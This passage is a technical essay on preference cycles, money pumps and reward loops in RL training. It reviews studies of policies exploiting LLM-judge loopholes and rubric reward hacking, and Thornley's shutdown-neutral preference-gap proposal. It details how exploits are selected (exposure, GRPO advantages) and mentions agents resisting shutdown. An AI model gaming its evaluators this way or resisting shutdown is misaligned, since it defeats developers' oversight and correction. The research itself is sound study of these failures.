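Foresight doesn't help either. It saved the academic from the dean's scheme only because an early swap led to a bad final contract. Here the evaluator rewards each swap as it happens, and nothing later cancels that reward. If the policy knows there will be exactly three offers, it will accept the last one, which is worth 0.9. Accepting the second is then worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.71 in total discounted reward, and accepting the first is worth about 2.44. A policy that looks only at the next reward also accepts all three offers, since each gives 0.9 immediately. The trader doesn't have to hide the plan, because a policy that understood the whole endless sequence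 would give up as much as 9 in reward to enter it.

The swap example is the shortest derivation of an exploitable policy from a cyclic evaluator. The earlier calculation for two-option menus did not show how the policy would respond to fees it had not seen in training. In the swap example, the fees are part of the training task, and circling is the exact optimum. The derivation assumes that training finds this optimum and that the policy keeps circling after training, when no evaluator rewards it. It also assumes that the evaluator rewards individual swaps, which a developer can avoid.

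### When a consistent judge has the same problem

The bicycle agent found a loop even though distance to the goal ranks all positions consistently, without cycles. The loop arose because the agent was rewarded for moving toward the goal but not penalized for moving away from it.

A judge with a consistent ranking can cause the same failure in trading. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and gives a reward of 1 for each approved swap. The policy can swap C for B and then B for A, collect 2, swap A back for C and start again. A penalty of 1 for each disapproved swap reduces the gain but doesn't remove it, because each loop contains two approved swaps and only one disapproved swap. With this penalty, a discount factor of 0.9 and the usual fees, the loop is still worth about 3.0 to a policy that starts with C.

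The table gives the reward for one lap of three swaps after 0.3 in fees, without discounting.

| What the evaluator pays for | Consistent judge, C → B → A → C | Three-judge panel, A → C → B → A |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for approved swaps | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| +1 for approved swaps, −1 for disapproved ones | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Difference between fitted scores | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Penalizing disapproved swaps doesn't help with the panel, because a policy that circles in the approved direction never makes one. Rewarding each swap by the difference between scores removes the loop in both columns. The developer loses nothing by using scores for the consistent judge, since scores of 3, 2 and 1 agree with every preference, but no scores agree with all three of the panel's majorities. If the developer compares every pair equally often, the panel's fitted scores are equal and every swap earns zero reward before the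 fee.

A reward loop can exist without a preference cycle, but when there is a cycle, no repair can remove the loop and still reward every swap that the majority approves. Jenner and colleagues' curl test detects the problem by comparing two routes with the same start, end and length. On the panel, going from A to B by way of C earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 before fees, while swapping A directly for B and then waiting earns 0 if disapproved swaps earn nothing. A potential-based bonus would be the same on both routes.

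Potential-based payments, however, can't give the policy a new goal. If the trading never ends and the only other reward is the fee, the optimal policy still refuses every swap after such payments are added. A developer who wants the policy to end up with A has to reward it for what it holds. In an episode with a fixed number of rounds and no discounting, paying the full score difference for each swap does this, because the payments add up to the final score minus the initial one. But the developer then needs a single score for each option again, which for the panel means breaking ties arbitrarily.

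### Answers that a judge overrates

Most language-model training rewards only the finished answer, not the steps between drafts, so it contains no loop of this kind. A policy can still exploit the evaluator by finding answers that the evaluator overrates. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how this starts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. An AI judge compared each answer with a reference solution and accepted or rejected it. This verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A separate rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct, but its verdicts were not used to train the policy.

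The six judges that Lyu and colleagues measured marked the policy's own answers well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers) of 0.93 to 0.99. But some also accepted answers with no mathematical content. Lyu and colleagues chose 14 patterns of such answers and measured how often each judge accepted each one.

They then multiplied three numbers to get what they call a pattern's exposure:

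exposure = answers per training step × share that use the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it

Each step used 256 answers. A pattern that makes up 1% of the answers and passes the judge three quarters of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 1.92, so training rewards it about twice per step. This was the lowest exposure at which the policy exploited any pattern in the main runs.

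Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of the policy's outputs that used it, were wrong and still passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. Patterns with higher exposure also began to spread sooner, roughly in proportion to their exposure.

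A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited the model that judge was fine-tuned from, which had an accuracy of 0.933, in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the dangerous patterns more often.

All 12 cases came from hard problems, which the untrained model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO explains why. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

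√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is about 2.5 when an empty answer is the only one accepted, and about 0.5 when it is one of six accepted answers. On easy problems, the policy's correct answers compete with the exploit for credit.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the policy didn't discover these patterns by itself. The untrained model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues taught it all 14 in a short fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning. In three control runs whose fine-tuning examples contained none of the patterns, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The results are therefore strong evidence about which loophole a policy will pick once it samples several, but little evidence of how often an ordinary training run would find one. In a smaller set of six runs, fine-tuning taught only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples,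 and exposure again predicted the first exploit every time.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a failure that arose without such preparation. The policy answered medical questions, and its reward was the sum of many separate criteria. Training raised its coverage of relevant content by 5 points and lowered the appropriateness of its answers by 28 points, to less than half the starting level. This happened at both model sizes and with every random seed. Two judges from other model families compared the answers without seeing the criteria. One preferred the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs, and the other preferred it in nearly all.

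### Error or incoherence

None of these failures needed a preference cycle. In the maths experiment, the judge accepted or rejected each answer separately, so for any one problem an answer's reward was its chance of being accepted. Rewards like these can't form a cycle, even when they are badly wrong. Ordinary false positives and a policy that sometimes wrote the kind of empty answer the judge accepted are enough to explain what happened.

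The medical reward combined several criteria that may well have conflicted, but adding them up still gives each answer one total. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two failures. In one, the judge credits an answer with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet. In the other, the judge applies the criteria correctly, but the list leaves out something that matters. The medical runs show signs of both. The damage appeared on criteria that the developers had kept out of training, which points to an incomplete list. The training judge's family also became more generous relative to an outside judge. The share of the physicians' criteria on which it passed answers that the outside judge failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half after.

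An increase in the gap between the training judge's scores and those of stronger judges is more informative than the gap itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* checks its training judge against three stronger models and credits a criterion only if all three agree, so a single judge would often give higher scores even without exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore looks for the training judge's score rising while a stronger judge's score falls. A judge that overrates one kind of answer can produce this pattern once the policy starts writing more of that kind, but a judge that is equally generous to every answer can't, because it raises all scores by the same amount.

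*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Noise that averages to zero doesn't push the policy in any lasting direction, whereas a bias in favour of certain answers pushes it towards them on every step. Such a bias is coherent. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Chasing the Tail*, errors at the top of the scale matter most, and over-optimization results from rewards that can't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. An empty answer that the judge accepts is a more extreme case, since it gets the same full reward as a correct one.

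Incoherence could still change what happens after the first exploit. Lyu and colleagues found several runs in which a second pattern overtook the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once one exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate earns a positive advantage. If every pattern has a fixed acceptance rate, each takeover moves the policy to a pattern with a higher rate, until it reaches the most acceptable pattern it still samples. A judge that compared answers in pairs and had cyclic preferences among three exploits could keep the policy moving from one to the next, as in repeated retraining.

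## Vetoes, minimum scores and trained preference gaps

Vetoes can also make an aggregated reward incoherent. The pizza committee had a preference gap between pepperoni and mushroom because each member could block a swap. Developers who build vetoes into training usually let one failed criterion cancel an answer's reward, or train on the lowest of several scores. They seldom let each criterion block a swap, as the committee's members could. Such rules may or may not be incoherent, depending on whether they apply to single answers, to averages over many answers, or to swaps.

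### Gates on single answers

A gate cancels an answer's reward if the answer fails a required check. *CARE* (2026) multiplies an ordinary quality score by a series of pass-or-fail checks against ways of gaming the reward, so a single failure makes the product zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an answer no reward if it scores below 0.5 on one essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with responses about images, removes credit for both the final answer and the other criteria when a response makes a listed mistake.

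Other rules are milder. *RUBAS* (2026) trains AI agents to behave safely. An agent that breaks a strict rule gets a penalty score only in that rule's dimension, so good scores in other dimensions can still make up for it. *MetaRubric* (2026) scores each criterion by the lowest of three assessments, then adds the scores.

All these rules give each answer one number, so they can't produce preference cycles or preference gaps. Two unsafe answers that both get zero can look like a gap, because they stay tied even if one becomes more thorough, which a reader would call an improvement. But the added thoroughness doesn't raise the reward, and any change that did would break the tie, so the evaluator is indifferent between the two answers.

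### Ties among blocked answers

In the exact solution for a KL-penalized policy, answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes a safe answer 1% of the time and two unsafe answers 60% and 39% of the time. The safe answer gets a reward of 1 and the unsafe ones get 0. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the safe answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the policy then writes it 99.6% of the time. The unsafe answers keep their ratio of 60 to 39, but the ratio hardly matters because the policy now writes them only 0.4% of the time in total.

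A real optimizer has to find the safe answer first. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers contains no success as (1 − p)^G, where p is each answer's chance of success. If p is 1% and each group has eight answers, 92% of groups contain no success.

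Such ties are common when an answer must meet many criteria at once. Suppose a policy meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently. Averaging the criteria would separate most of the answers in a group of eight. An all-or-nothing rule passes 10.7% of answers and rejects all eight in 40% of groups. With twenty criteria, it passes 1.2% of answers and rejects all eight in 91% of groups.

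*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this effect in its medical experiments. When one version of the reward merged all the criteria into a single all-or-nothing verdict, about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards under every random seed. The paper links these ties to a weaker learning signal. The policy trained on this merged reward covered somewhat less of the relevant content than one trained with several separate verdicts (33.5 against 35.0), though its answers were just as appropriate.

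*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out that in a tied group, the KL penalty, if the developer uses one, is the only part of the update left. The penalty favours none of the sampled answers. Without it, a tied group contributes nothing, and the policy's behaviour on that prompt changes only through training on other prompts. In the paper's training runs, on agents that operate phone screens, tied groups persisted throughout and tended to become more common.

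Near-ties are more dangerous than exact ties because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. If seven answers score 0 and one scores 0.001, that one gets an advantage of about 2.5, almost the same as if it had scored 1. *TRCA* (2026) sets the advantages in an exactly tied group to zero so that the division doesn't amplify numerical noise. This doesn't help if the judge wrongly passes one of eight bad answers, because the group is no longer tied and that answer alone gets a positive advantage.

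### What gates are for

Developers accept these ties because a plain sum lets a response make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. The medical policy whose appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 was trained on such a sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. Appropriateness rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss.

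When criteria are summed, meeting one of them slightly more often always adds the same reward, but when they are grouped, the added reward is proportional to the chance that all the others in the group hold. In a group of five equally weighted criteria that hold independently, the fifth adds about twice as much reward as under a sum if each of the other four holds 80% of the time, but only 4% as much if each holds 30% of the time. A policy therefore gains little from meeting a few easy criteria in groups where it fails most of the others.

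The experiment doesn't show that a strict gate is the best way to do this. A full version of the method, which also rewrote the criteria and added conditions that void a group, scored 36.8. Allowing partial credit for each group gave 36.3, and letting the judge read the whole list and return one overall score gave 36.7. No criterion earns points on its own in any of these variants, and their scores differ by less than the variation between seeds.

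### When rewards disagree about an answer

A developer can also apply the veto to the training update instead of the reward. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate advantage for each reward and looks for answers whose advantages have opposite signs, such as one that is more useful than the group's average but less harmless. Its strict filter drops every such answer from the update. These conflicts persisted throughout training for both usefulness and harmlessness. When models were trained to call software tools, conflicts faded quickly in some and lasted longer in others. Conflicts were also more common early in training with three rewards than with two.

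In a group of two answers, this filter behaves like the pizza committee. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.9. The filter drops both because each is above average on one reward and below average on the other. It still drops both if the first answer improves to 0.95 and 0.55. This is a real preference gap, because the filter would favour the improved answer over the original if they were paired.

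The filter can leave two answers unranked in one group but rank them in another. Adding a third answer that scores 0 on both rewards lowers the averages, so the first two answers are now above average on both and the filter keeps them. The improved answer then gets a larger push than its rival.

The evidence that strict filtering helps is weak. Strict filtering raised tool-calling accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the best competing method on three models, but the standard deviations across five runs were larger than those gains. With three rewards, a softer filter that kept mild disagreements led to higher accuracy than the strict one on all three models.

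Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Synergy*, penalize images on which two rewards conflict. They trained an image generator to depict a given subject and follow a text prompt. With equal weights on the two rewards, the likeness improved but the generator got worse at following prompts. Giving the prompt reward more weight prevented this but made the likeness worse. They therefore added a term that depends on the product of the two advantages. Under equal weights, an image with an advantage of +1 on one reward and −1 on the other would normally have a total advantage of zero. The extra term lowers this total by 0.76 times an adjustable strength, so training makes such images less likely.

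### The repeated coin flip

A minimum behaves differently if the developer first averages each criterion's scores over many answers and then takes the lowest average. Suppose option A scores 1 on the first of two criteria and 0 on the second, while option B scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. If the developer takes the minimum for each answer, A and B both get 0, so a coin flip between them is also worth 0. But the coin flip averages 0.5 on each criterion, so the lowest average is 0.5.

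This rule still ranks every lottery by a single number, so it contains no cycle. Unusually, though, it ranks a lottery above every outcome the lottery can produce, so a chooser that reapplies the rule after each flip can be exploited.

Suppose the coin has landed on A, and a trader offers another flip for a fee of 0.1, which lowers both scores. The chooser compares

keep A: min(1, 0) = 0

flip again: min(0.5, 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.4

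and pays. The coin then lands on A or B, and the chooser faces the same comparison. Both sides are now lower by the fee already paid, but another flip still looks better by 0.4. After ten flips, the chooser has paid 1 and holds either A or B, as it did at the start. It would have paid any fee below 0.5.

Foresight limits the chooser's losses here. If the chooser knows there will be exactly ten offers, it knows it will accept the last one. The earlier flips would cost money without changing the final odds, so it refuses them and pays only for the last one.

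A policy optimized over the whole episode pays nothing. Suppose the first flip is free and the developer scores each complete plan by its lowest average:

| Plan after the first flip | First criterion | Second criterion | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flip once more | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Flip once more only if the result is A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Flip ten more times | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

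The best plan is to keep the result of the first coin flip. That flip has already balanced the two criteria by the standard the developer applied to the whole plan, so a second flip would only cost money.

Training could produce a policy that keeps its option or one that pays for a coin flip between A and B, depending on how the developer groups episodes when averaging. Suppose half the training episodes start with A and half with B, and each offers one flip for a fee of 0.1. If the developer averages over all episodes before taking the minimum, always keeping scores 0.5 and always flipping scores 0.4, so training favours keeping. If the developer takes a separate minimum for each starting option, keeping scores 0 and flipping scores 0.4, so training favours flipping. A policy trained the second way would pay for every flip if it were deployed in a longer series of offers.

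Constraints on averages produce a similar tie. Suppose a developer wants the highest average score on the first criterion, provided that the average on the second is at least 0.5. The best policy chooses A half the time. A standard method adds the second score to the reward, multiplied by a weight that rises when the policy breaks the constraint and falls when the policy exceeds the required average. A then earns 1 and B earns the weight. Without a KL penalty, the policy always chooses A when the weight is below 1 and B when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the options tie, and the reward no longer determines how often to choose each. The policy can swing between A and B as the weight adjusts, although a KL penalty makes the change gradual.

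### A committee that approves every swap

The pizza committee's members can veto swaps, so nobody can exploit the committee with a money pump. Each approved swap leaves every member at least as well off, so no series of approved swaps can return the committee to its original pizza minus a fee that all the members would rather have kept.

Any finite set of preferences that is transitive and has no cycles can come from a committee that must agree unanimously. The committee can have one member for each full ranking that agrees with all the existing preferences. If the preferences put A above B, every member does too. If they leave A and B unranked, some members put A first and others put B first, so the committee blocks a swap in either direction. A much smaller committee is usually enough, such as two members for the four pizzas with pepperoni, mushrooms, both or neither.

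The committee keeps whichever single-topping pizza it already has. If it has neither and must choose one, something other than the vetoes has to break the tie.

*Why Not Subagents?*, a sequel to the essay that introduced the committee, argues that avoiding exploitation is not enough. Its two members, David and John, give the available pizzas these scores:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
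| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Each could gain by giving up some of his vetoes if the other did the same.

For example, suppose the committee starts with mushroom a quarter of the time and with anchovy otherwise. It gets one offer, which is anchovy if it has mushroom and pepperoni if it has anchovy. The two members can agree in advance how often each will give way:

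| Agreement | Ends with mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both always give way | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John always gives way, David a third of the time | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would reject the second agreement because it lowers his average. The third agreement leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so both members gain. The essay's contracts use random numbers so that the members can set the probabilities to keep the disputed option as common as before.

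The argument applies whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this strong incompleteness. The original pizza committee's preferences become strongly incomplete once mushroom with extra cheese is on the menu, because the committee prefers it to plain mushroom but doesn't rank pepperoni against either. According to the essay, members will keep making contracts until no such case remains, and the committee will then act as if it maximized a single utility function. This would matter for training because an optimizer could complete the preferences as a contract does.

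The essay presents the argument as informal and lists several problems with it. In the argument, the members look only at the next swap while trading but think about the whole future when they negotiate. This difference makes more sense if a designer, evolution or a training algorithm shapes the preferences beforehand. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, they may also fail to find probabilities that suit them both, although they might be able to bet on the disagreement.

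### Keeping the gaps without the losses

The committee misses out on gains because it keeps its current pizza whenever it has no preference, and because it judges each swap separately. An agent can have the same preference gaps without doing either. It could compare whole plans and reject any plan that another one beats by both members' standards.

Such an agent would reject the first row of the table, because the third row is better for both members. It would have no preference between the second and third rows, since David does better in one and John in the other. It would also still have a preference gap between mushroom and anchovy, so if it had to choose one and expected no further offers, it could pick either. The offers it expects restrict which plans it will consider, but they don't give it a complete ranking. An agent that expects the wrong offers may miss a gain, whether or not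 its preferences are complete.

A money pump can still exploit the agent if it sometimes accepts swaps between unranked options. Suppose it holds a mushroom pizza with extra cheese. A trader offers to swap it for a pepperoni pizza, and then to swap the pepperoni for a plain mushroom pizza. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, because it doesn't rank pepperoni against either mushroom pizza. If it accepts each swap with probability one half, it ends up with plain mushroom a quarter of the time, even though it prefers the extra cheese and could have kept it.

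An agent can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Giving up an option in a swap counts as turning it down. After swapping the mushroom with extra cheese for pepperoni, the agent would refuse plain mushroom.

An agent with transitive preferences can always follow the rule without giving up an option it prefers, and if it does, it never ends up with its starting option minus a fee. Suppose its current option is not worse than anything it has turned down. If it is offered something better, it can accept, because anything better than the new option would also be better than the current one, and it has turned down nothing of that kind. If the offer is worse or unranked, it can keep what it has. The argument for accepting a better offer relies on transitivity, so it fails for cyclic preferences.

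The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past. The agent might otherwise take plain mushroom over pepperoni, but not after giving up the extra cheese. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about past choices. He also objects that sticking to a plan gives no protection when the chooser prefers to deviate, but that objection doesn't apply here because the agent doesn't prefer the swap it refuses. A developer would need to check whether the trained policy follows the rule.

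### Training an agent to choose at random

Preference gaps could also be useful. *Why Not Subagents?* was partly a response to Elliott Thornley's proposal to use them to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable agent that won't resist being switched off. An agent that prefers longer runs to shorter ones has a reason to prevent shutdown, so Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, an agent trained to make money should prefer earning more to earning less in runs of the same length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one, however much each earns.

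Here an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Ordinary training doesn't encourage random choice, because when an agent can see everything relevant about its situation, some non-random policy is always among the best. Thornley therefore hides the agent's earlier choices from it and lowers the reward when it repeatedly chooses the same length. He and his coauthors tested this method on simple reinforcement learning agents and found that it worked well.

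A small example shows why it can work. Suppose an agent plays two rounds and chooses a short or a long run in each. A run earns 1 point, or half a point if the agent chose the same length in the first round. If it chooses the long run with probability p each time, its expected total is

1.5 + p(1 − p)

This is 1.5 if it always chooses the same length and reaches its maximum of 1.75 when p is one half. The first choice must be hidden, because an agent that remembered it could choose long and then short, earning 2 points every time without needing to choose at random.

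The example also shows how a trained preference gap can fail when one option improves enough. If the long run earns L points and the short run earns 1, the best value of p is (2L − 1)/(L + 1), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. At L = 1.2 the agent chooses the long run 64% of the time, so it still lacks a preference, but at L = 2 it always chooses the long run.

Dividing each run's points by the most the agent could have earned in a run of that length fixes this. The best short run and the best long run are then both worth 1, so the agent again chooses each length half the time, but it still has a reason to earn as much as it can within each length. The reward that produces the gap is coherent, because it gives every pair of rounds a single total.

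An agent that passes a test of random choice could still end up worse off after a series of swaps. Suppose it has started a short run worth 5 points. It is offered a switch to a long run, and then a switch back to a short run worth 4. If it treats each offer as a fresh choice between different lengths and picks at random, it ends with the worse short run a quarter of the time. To avoid this, it has to remember the better run it gave up. It can do so even if its choices in earlier rounds are hidden from it, because it only has to remember what happened within the current round.

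If training includes such offers, the agent can learn from the reward to refuse the second switch. The worse short run is worth only 0.8 after its score is divided by that of the best available short run, so the agent does better if it chooses between lengths at random at the first offer and never switches back to the worse run. If training contains only single choices between a short run and a long one, the reward doesn't determine what the agent will do at the second offer. A test for exploitation would give the trained agent both offers in sequence and count how often it ends with the 4-point run.

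## Preference cycles measured in trained language models

Researchers can test a trained language model for preference cycles by offering it pairs of options many times and checking whether its choices are transitive, meaning that they fit a ranking. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 this way in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. Five were base models, trained only to predict text. The other five were Chat or Instruct versions, trained further on example conversations and human preferences. The models' choices were mostly transitive, and every violation came from a Chat or Instruct version.

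### Gambles designed to produce cycles

The models chose between gambles from earlier experiments on people. The psychologist Amos Tversky used some of them in 1969, including this set:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

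Neighbouring gambles have nearly the same chance of winning, so someone might ignore the chances and choose the larger prize, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the difference in chances between A and E is hard to ignore, so the same person might choose E over A, which completes a cycle.

Song and colleagues used five sets of five gambles. Each model saw every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across the ten models. The formats showed chances as fractions or percentages, and prizes as plain numbers, with the word "dollars" or a dollar sign. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they couldn't reason before choosing.

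Because the answers vary from one seed to the next, Song and colleagues needed a definition of transitivity for probabilities, and they tested two. Weak stochastic transitivity says that a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also pick A over C at least half the time. The mixture model says that the chooser draws a ranking at random each time and follows it. With up to five options, this is possible exactly when every triple satisfies

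P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The three-judge panel shows why the definitions differ. Its vote shares come from three rankings, so they satisfy the mixture model (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1), but its majorities form a cycle. Conversely, a model that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, has no cycle but fails the mixture model, because the same sum is 1.2.

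Song and colleagues tested each definition of transitivity 300 times, once for every combination of language model, gamble set and format. They counted a violation when an unrestricted statistical model explained the answers more than about three times as well as the transitive one. The mixture model failed 10 times. Weak stochastic transitivity failed once, so they found evidence of a cycle in a language model's usual choices in only one of 300 tests. Seven of the 11 violations came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

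### Does the Llama result show inheritance?

The violations appeared in the fine-tuned models and not in the base models, as they should if preference training passes an evaluator's cycles on to the policy. Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be responsible but say they cannot determine the cause, and they did not examine the reward or the preference data. Fine-tuning also changes many other things, including how a model reacts to the format of a question. To show that the policy inherited a cycle, researchers would have to find the same cycle, in the same direction, in the evaluator that Meta used.

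The base models may also have passed because they favored one answer position. Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would appear to choose each gamble half the time, which easily satisfies the mixture model.

However, the experiment could have missed mild cycles. About 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five options satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so the test started with a 12% probability that the model's choices did too. It counted a violation only if the answers lowered that probability below 4%. The model answered each pair 20 times per format. If its other choices are clear, a three-way cycle reaches the threshold only when the model makes each of the three choices at least 16 times. The policy trained on two-option menus at β = 0.1, which picks the majority's favourite 84% of the time,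 would make each choice about 17 times. A policy that copied the panel's two-thirds vote shares would make each about 13 times, and would normally pass both tests.

### Cycles from next-word prediction

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that next-word prediction itself makes language models cycle, with or without preference training. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word and chooses its answer from those probabilities. If somebody asks it to choose between two actions, its answer reflects how likely each choice is as a continuation of the text. Suppose the model's answers about A, B and C reflect these probabilities for four rankings:

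| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60%, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives its most probable answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with rankings in place of voters. If the model samples its answers instead, any two different rankings are enough to make it sometimes inconsistent.

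The argument's first main premise is that the model's answers to different questions all reflect the same probabilities over rankings. The second is that the model remains uncertain between rankings, because it learned from varied text and because training methods penalize extreme predictions. Goldstein concludes that a language model's preferences over actions are "architecturally guaranteed to be intransitive".

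"Guaranteed" is too strong, because if one ranking has more than half the probability, the most probable answer to every question follows that ranking and there is no cycle. There is often no cycle even when no ranking has a majority. With probabilities of 40% for A, B, C, 30% for A, C, B and 30% for B, A, C, the most probable answers rank the options A, B, C. Liu and colleagues' simulation of populations also applies here, and it found that only about 6% of the ways to divide weight among the six rankings produce a cycle. Goldstein replies that a model with enough rankings will have some triple that cycles, but this isn't so if, for example, every triple contains an option that no ranking puts last among the three.

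Goldstein sets aside reinforcement learning from human feedback because a model trained with it still chooses words by their probabilities. But this training can undermine the premise about uncertainty. Pre-training teaches a model to match the variety of its text, while reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable and can leave the model almost certain of its choice.

The mixture model also limits how strong a cycle of Goldstein's kind can be. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the probabilities of the three steps add up to at most 2 and can't all exceed two thirds. A model that makes each of the three choices 84% of the time when sampled must have acquired its cycle in another way. The one cycle that Song and colleagues found also failed the mixture test, so mixed rankings don't explain it. Their base models, to which Goldstein's argument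 applies most directly, showed no cycles, but a cycle with 60% at each step would have been too weak for the study to detect.

### Larger models and distant options

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that larger language models have more coherent preferences. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. Each model answered 20 times per pair, ten times with the outcomes in each order. The researchers then estimated the probability that a random triple of outcomes formed a preference cycle. This probability fell sharply with model size, to below 1% in the largest models.

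They also compared GPT-4o with a simulated model that answers at random. They report a log cycle probability of −0.484 for the random model and −1.61 for GPT-4o. If these are base-10 logarithms, the probabilities are about 33% and 2.5%. GPT-4o gave its more common answer 90.3% of the time on average. The random model did so 58.7% of the time, about what 20 coin tosses per pair would produce.

The 90.3% figure also limits how much option order could have mattered. A model that always picks the first option would choose each option half the time when both orders are pooled, so GPT-4o could have chosen purely by order on at most 19% of the pairs. The figure is also evidence against Goldstein's premise. Mixed rankings can produce a cycle among three options only if, for at least one pair, the model picks its preferred option no more than two thirds of the time. GPT-4o seems to have chosen more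 consistently than that on most pairs.

The cycle rate depends partly on how far apart the options are in value. Suppose a chooser has one consistent ranking, makes Bradley-Terry errors and answers once per pair. If it picks each option over the next one down 80% of the time, it will produce a cycle in 7.5% of triples. If the options are far enough apart that it does so 98.2% of the time, the rate falls to about 0.06%. Most random triples from such a varied list probably contain large differences. Larger models, which Mazeika and colleagues find to be more decisive, could then have fewer cycles only because they make fewer random errors.

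### Looking for cycles through small improvements

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for cycles among options that are close together. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. In one ladder, a person feels happy for ten minutes, and the versions range from a faint flicker of contentment to greater happiness than they have ever felt. The models ranked the versions against each other with an average accuracy of 97.3%.

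The researchers then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder. A model that prefers version 3 to an alternative should also prefer version 4 to it, because version 4 is better. In an example on the website for *Incoherent Values?*, the alternative is saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5 chose human happiness over saving the alligator less often when the happiness increased from version 3 to version 4, and again from version 6 to version 7.

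Suppose a model prefers version 3 to the alligator and the alligator to version 4. If it starts with version 4, someone can offer it the alligator and then version 3. The model accepts both swaps and ends up with a version it considers worse than version 4, without paying a fee. The small improvement has the same role as the extra cheese in the pizza example.

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's rate of choosing the ladder option ever fell as the versions improved. Across 16 model configurations, the rate never fell in 59.5% of the curves on average. The drops in the other curves were not because the models ignored the ladder, since a version's position helped predict held-out choices on about 95% of the ladders.

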